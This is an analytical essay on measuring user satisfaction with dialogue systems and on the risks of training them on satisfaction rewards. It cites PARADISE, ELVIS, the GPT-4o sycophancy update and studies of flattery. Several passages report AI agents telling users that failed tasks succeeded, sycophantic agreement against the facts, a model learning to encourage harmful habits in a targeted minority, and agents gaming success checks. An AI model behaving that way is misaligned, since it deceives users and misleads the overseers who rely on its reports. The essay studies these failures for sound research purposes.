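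The study has too few conversations for its number of measures to support that conclusion. With 32 conversations, 21 random measures would give an average R-squared of 21/31, or 0.68. The real measures together gave 0.73, and their adjusted R-squared is only 0.16. The three surviving measures account for about 37 percent of the variation (a figure inferred from the elimination steps), and the best three of 21 random measures would account for roughly a third.

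The three measures are also hard to interpret. The count of "given data" turns correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so its weight may only mean that satisfaction was lower after long conversations. The assistant took the initiative 36 times, 12 of them in a single conversation, which could have decided the sign of the initiative measure's weight.

Task success was the last of 18 measures removed from the regression, with a p-value of 0.13. Its values ranged from 0.55 to 1.80, so it was not the success measure that PARADISE defines, which is kappa and can't exceed 1. With 32 conversations, the removal of task success could mean that users don't care about correctness or that the sample was too small to detect that they do. The direct comparison between the programmers' agreement and the experts' answers is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the regression.

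### Success that users can see

Other studies found a clear link between success and satisfaction. In the Communicator calls of 2000, task completion had the largest weight of any measure in predicting satisfaction. In Bernard and Balog's test of film recommenders, ranking systems by success rate matched the users' order for most pairs. Callers could hear whether the itinerary they had planned was right, and a recommender succeeded when the user accepted a film. The programmers, by contrast, could not tell from the conversation whether Copilot had found the right code. This suggests that success raises satisfaction when users can tell that they have succeeded.

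Some failures are obvious to users in coding. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that satisfaction falls as conversations about code get longer, largely because they turn into rounds of generating code and fixing it. Bug fixing made up 71.4 percent of requests in conversations of 14 turns. A programmer who runs faulty code gets an error message, but a user gets no such warning when an assistant misreads a privacy law.

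Li and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. On tasks meant to change something on a website, they compared simulated users' opinions before and after the users learned what had actually changed. Before they learned this, a random successful run was rated higher than a random failed one 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, the figure was 76 percent. The table shows how learning what had changed affected opinions of failed runs.

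| Failed runs | Rating before the check | Rating after | Judged done before | Judged done after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 3.55 | 2.39 | 56% | 27% |
| 138 in which the agent stopped as the user had asked | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
| 205 other failures on tasks the agent had completed with the original wording | 3.25 | 2.42 | 46% | 27% |

The users in the middle row had asked for a draft or a review and got one, yet they were much less satisfied with the agent after the check. The language model playing the user still had the original instruction, which called for a finished booking or a sent message, and seems to have judged by that. Part of the improvement from 62 to 76 percent therefore comes from users judging by the checker's standard instead of their own request. But the last row, which leaves out those cases, also shows a real drop in satisfaction, so the check did reveal failures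 that users had missed.

Users may miss failures because agents misreport them. In 75 of the 205 other failures, the agent's final message did not match what it had done. Before the check, users judged 55 percent of these tasks done, against 41 percent of those where the message was accurate. On information tasks that lost points, the rate of misreporting ranged from 12 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 60 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B. Comparing models by ratings at the end of the conversation would favour an agent that reports success when it has failed.

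These users were simulated, and two human annotators did not agree closely with their ratings. The annotators gave the same rating as the simulated user about 37 percent of the time before the check, and 32 and 36 percent of the time after it. The share of ratings within one point of each other fell from nearly 80 percent to 65 percent. The simulated users were also inconsistent. In the hiring task where one agent left the job offer unsent and got 5 out of 5, another agent that did the same for the same simulated user got 2. Ratings from real users before and after they check the result would be much stronger evidence. A company could collect them by asking again once a refund should have arrived.

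### Whether people know what helped them

Some outcomes are hard for users to judge even afterwards. Students, for example, may not notice how much they have learned from a tutor. With Forbes-Riley and Litman's physics tutor, formulas for predicting test scores worked much better on other students than formulas for predicting satisfaction, although including an earlier test score helped. A developer who checked measures from the logs only against satisfaction might have discarded some that help predict learning.

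Even experienced programmers can misjudge whether a tool saved them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks with AI actually took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers may still have liked the tools for making the work less tiring. A satisfaction rating would then fairly report their experience, but it would mislead a company that adopted the tools to save time.

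Newer tools have probably changed the result, but the follow-up study doesn't reliably show by how much. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18 percent less time for ten developers from the first study and 4 percent less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for that reason, and others declined to take part. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

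The developers' preferences thus contained some information about how useful the tools were, since people who refuse to give up a tool for $50 an hour probably get something from it. But their estimates of how much they get depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI makes it much faster to build a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built, but the dashboard may not be worth much. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

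Hornbæk found the same confusion in research on other kinds of software. A study of a customised version of Microsoft Word asked people how well they could learn its features, then reported in its abstract that they had been better able to learn. Of the 180 studies in the review, 40 neither measured nor controlled whether users completed their tasks accurately. Hornbæk also cites a meta-analysis of employees' performance in which ratings and objective measures had an average correlation of 0.389, so each accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in the other.

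ISO 9241, the usability standard Hornbæk uses, lists effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as separate parts of usability. A developer can follow it by validating one set of metrics against ratings and another against verified outcomes. When a new version raises satisfaction but lowers success, the developer can read the conversations where the two measures disagree. Some will contain a proper refusal that annoyed the customer, and others will contain a cheerful report of a change the agent never made.

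## Training a system to raise its predicted satisfaction

A developer who can predict satisfaction from logs can also train a system to raise the prediction. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different responses, receives a numerical reward for each conversation, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards. A formula like PARADISE's can calculate the reward for thousands of practice conversations, so nobody has to rate them.

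The formula is less reliable for training than for measurement. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with satisfaction, and training produces conversations that score two standard deviations above average on the metric. Even if the relationship between the two stays the same, satisfaction in those conversations will be only about one standard deviation above average, because training favors conversations that the metric overrates as well as good ones.

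The loss can be much greater when training produces conversations unlike any in the data. The formula fitted to the 16 invented train calls was

predicted rating = 3.33 + 2.12 × kappa − 0.116 × repairs

The formula gives 4.29 to a call that gets all four details right after ten repairs, but 4.31 to a failed call that gets only two right with no repairs. This did not matter for the original calls, because every caller with ten repairs or fewer got all four details right. But a system in training could learn to get such scores by never reading back what it heard. Callers would then have nothing to correct, and some would hang up believing a wrong departure time. In the original data, accurate recognition led to both few repairs and satisfied callers, but training can reduce repairs without satisfying callers.

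### An email assistant trained on a PARADISE formula

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, trained ELVIS, AT&T's telephone email service, to choose how to conduct a call. ELVIS could lead the caller through one question at a time or let the caller speak freely. It also had three ways to summarise a folder and three ways to handle a request that matched several messages. In the first phase it chose at random, and 73 people made three calls each. Walker fitted a formula to their ratings, with all terms as z-scores:

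performance = 0.27 × reported task completion + 0.54 × recognition score − 0.09 × interruption rate + 0.15 × rejection rate

The formula accounted for 39 percent of the variation in ratings, and for 38 percent on average in calls held out from the fitting. The last weight is odd because it gives a higher reward to calls with more rejections, the messages in which ELVIS tells the caller that it did not understand. ELVIS had little scope to exploit this because it handled rejections in a fixed way. A system that could decide when to reject an utterance might have learned to do it more often.

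The reward arrives only when the call ends, so the algorithm works backwards from there:

value of a choice = sum over next states of (probability of the state × value of the best choice in it)

Walker estimated the probabilities from the 219 calls. ELVIS had over a million combinations of choices, but the algorithm did not have to try each one, because every call that passed through a state helped to estimate the values of the choices there. It learned that ELVIS should lead the caller, read out the first matching message immediately, and give short summaries. The exception was the start of a call, where a fuller summary did slightly better, but Walker left this exception out of the final version.

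Six new users then did the same tasks with these choices fixed. Average satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, up from 27.5 in the random phase (p = 0.047). The gain is uncertain because calls that ELVIS led in the random phase had already averaged 28.9, and the 18 test calls came from only six people. The formula doesn't explain the gain. Completion rose from 85 to 94 percent, which by a rough estimate would raise predicted satisfaction by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The recognition score hardly changed, and interruptions doubled, which lowers the predicted rating. Calls also took 18 percent longer. The new users may have liked something that the formula leaves out, or they may have been easier to please.

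### A music player trained on simulated drivers

ELVIS already existed when Walker collected the ratings. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted a reward for a system that nobody had built yet, a car music player that presents search results by voice or on a screen. Six hidden people played the part of the system in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, while 21 volunteers asked for songs and steered a driving simulator. Rieser and Lemon fitted a formula to the volunteers' ratings of how easy the tasks were:

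reward = −20.2 × number of turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The formula for predicted satisfaction accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in users' ratings. Its presentation score came from a questionnaire, which a simulated user can't fill in, so Rieser and Lemon replaced the score during training with curves that depend on the number of songs presented. The curve for the screen peaks at about 15 songs, and the one for speech turns negative at four. The system then practised on about 20,000 conversations with a simulated user built from the same experiment.

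In the final test, 17 people did 12 tasks each, typing their requests and alternating between the trained system and one that imitated the average hidden operator. On seven-point scales, they rated ease of the task 5.51 with the trained system and 4.78 with the imitation, and willingness to use the system in future 4.68 and 3.86. This is better evidence than the ELVIS test because the same people used both versions. But the imitation was easy to beat, since users were supposed to be driving and it displayed 52 songs on average. The trained system displayed nine, and a simple limit on the length of lists might have produced much of the gain.

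The average reward rose so much, from −628 to +38, because the screen curve penalises very long lists heavily. A developer who saw only the reward would have known that the trained system was better, but not that the improvement for users was about 0.7 of a point.

### Higher estimated satisfaction with fewer successes

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), used Interaction Quality, the experts' rating of each exchange from 1 to 5, as the reward. Their model estimated it from 16 measures, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of repeated questions. They trained the model on 200 calls to a bus-information service, and its estimate was within one point of the experts' rating 89 percent of the time. The model needs no information about the caller's goal, so a developer can use it for services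 whose callers nobody has surveyed. The reward was

reward = 5 × (estimated quality − 1) − number of turns

For comparison, they trained other systems on a reward of 20 for a successful call, minus the number of turns. Simulated callers used six services to look for restaurants, hotels, laptops or televisions, and the system misunderstood them at three different rates. The table averages the published results over the six services.

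| Errors in understanding | Success rate, trained on success | Success rate, trained on quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| 15% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 30% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 2.47 | 2.87 |

Training on quality raised estimated quality in all 18 combinations of service and error rate. It lowered the success rate in 13, including all four where the change in success was statistically significant. The largest drop was in a hotel service with a 15 percent error rate, where success fell from 79 to 66 percent. A likely reason is that a system has to ask again when it mishears people, and repeated questions lower its estimated quality. The rise in estimated quality is weak evidence that callers would be happier, because the same model supplied both the training reward and the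 final scores.

Ultes and colleagues therefore paid workers to telephone the Cambridge restaurant service. They trained two systems on each of three rewards: success, estimated quality, and the worker's own rating from 1 to 6. Success rates were about the same for all three, and workers were slightly more satisfied with the systems trained on estimated quality or on their own ratings than with those trained on success. In simulation, this service had lost at most 1 point of success at the two lower error rates and 8 points at the highest, so the test with real callers doesn't rule out larger losses elsewhere, such as the 13 points lost in the hotel service. The researchers suggested combining success and satisfaction in the reward when recognition is poor. In *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*, Ultes and Maier reported that a better estimator led to higher estimated satisfaction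 at similar success rates, again in simulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All three systems chose from a short list of actions that their developers had written. A language model can write anything, so it has many more ways to raise its reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

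For an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it tried to please users at the expense of being useful. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Because the changes were combined, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

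OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had also used as a reward signal, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved.

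The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

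### How users rate flattering answers

Flattery raises ratings in experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering model's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a less flattering model's, in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the flattering model more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept challenging each version's factual answers.

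| Instruction to the model | Correct answers after challenges | Satisfaction (five-point scale), compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and gentle in disagreement | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree and validate, even against the facts | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Users liked the accurate version least, although its instructions also told it to be respectful. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the other three, so making an already agreeable model more flattering did not detectably change its ratings. A reward based on these ratings would therefore hardly penalise a model whose accuracy fell from 60 percent to 9 percent. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. Naveed and Fain point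 out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so users may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Obvious flattery can backfire. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read critical to gushing replies to someone describing a conflict. Readers gave neutral or mildly supportive replies the highest ratings for trust and competence, and rated flattering ones lower. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant compared an assistant that was both agreeable and complimentary to a "yes man" whom people don't take seriously. But some users took an assistant's agreement for genuine support, which the researchers thought was especially likely when the assistant's tone was neutral. Training on ratings may therefore produce agreement that users don't notice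 more often than it produces lavish praise.

Live ratings show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that a classifier had flagged as able to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, the share was well below average for actions and value judgements but still above average for beliefs. This is because people can regret an action but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold. Other harms may appear only after the rating, in the user's dealings with other people, as the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests.

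### Training on simulated thumbs

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training on user feedback continues until the reward stops rising. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

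The model behaved well almost everywhere at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2 percent of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from the background information it received about each user, and treated everyone else properly.

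Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and when 2 percent of users were affected, they matched the original model's. Adding safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

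No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, so how often real users reward harmful answers is still an open question. But the 2 percent result makes that frequency less important, because a small minority would be enough.

### Precautions in training

Collecting new ratings after each round of training corrects the predictor's mistakes on the kinds of conversation the system now has. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this in simulation. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns to predict people's preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The researchers used a second model in place of people, so they always knew the true score. Each round of new ratings narrowed the gap between predicted and true scores, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and the gap never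 closed. New ratings correct only mistakes in predicting what users like, so they would not have fixed GPT-4o if users really did like the flattery.

A developer who trains a system to raise its predicted satisfaction needs a measure of success that is not part of the reward. Ultes and colleagues found the losses in their experiment only because they measured success separately, and checking the bookings database would have exposed the false claims in Williams and colleagues' booking setting. Success can also go into the reward, as Ultes and colleagues suggest, but training can exploit a success measure too. An agent trained to pass the airline checks in τ²-bench could pass nearly half of them by never changing the database. The final check should therefore be separate from the reward, such as having experts read a random sample of conversations. The sample has to be large enough to include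 affected users. If 2 percent of users are affected, a sample of 100 conversations will miss all of them 13 percent of the time, and it takes about 150 to bring that below 5 percent.

Refitting the weights in the satisfaction formula matters because users care about different things once training has fixed the system's worst faults. Walker expected the ELVIS formula to change as callers gained experience. Rieser and Lemon refitted their formula to the ratings from the final test.

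| Ratings used | Task completion | Presentation score | Number of turns | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operators | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Imitation of the operators | Dropped | 0.54 | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| Trained system | Dropped | 0.49 | −0.36 | 0.48 |

The signs of the weights stayed the same, which supports the original reward, but their sizes are only roughly comparable because the first row comes from a five-point scale. The two later formulas are almost identical, and each predicted the other's ratings well, but the same 17 people supplied both sets of ratings, and the presentation score comes from the same questionnaire as the rating. Completion dropped out of the formula because almost everyone finished the tasks. If the developer used the new formula for another round of training, nothing in the reward would stop the system from failing more often. The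 formula that Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted to Copilot conversations also has no weight on correctness, and they warned against optimising it. A developer can keep the earlier weight on success while refitting the others, or reject any version whose success rate falls below a fixed level.

The remaining precaution is to limit how far the system can move from the conversations behind the formula. ELVIS had such a limit built in, since every combination of its choices let callers finish their tasks. In the RLHF simulations, the most robust method was to restart each round from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one, though this left less room for improvement. Developers of language models also commonly subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, that grows as the trained model's replies become less like the original's. With this penalty, the best the model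 can do is to shift the odds of a kind of reply according to its advantage in predicted rating:

new odds = old odds × e^(advantage / β)

Suppose 1 percent of the original model's replies are flattering, and flattery earns 0.64 points more than other replies, the same as the gap between the first two versions in Naveed and Fain's study. After training, 86 percent of replies will be flattering with β at 0.1, 20 percent with β at 0.2, and 3.5 percent with β at 0.5. But the penalty limits a real improvement worth 0.64 points just as much. It also preserves the original model's faults. In Naveed and Fain's study, the version with no special instructions already agreed with users' stated opinions 72 percent of the time on one benchmark, where 50 percent would be neutral.
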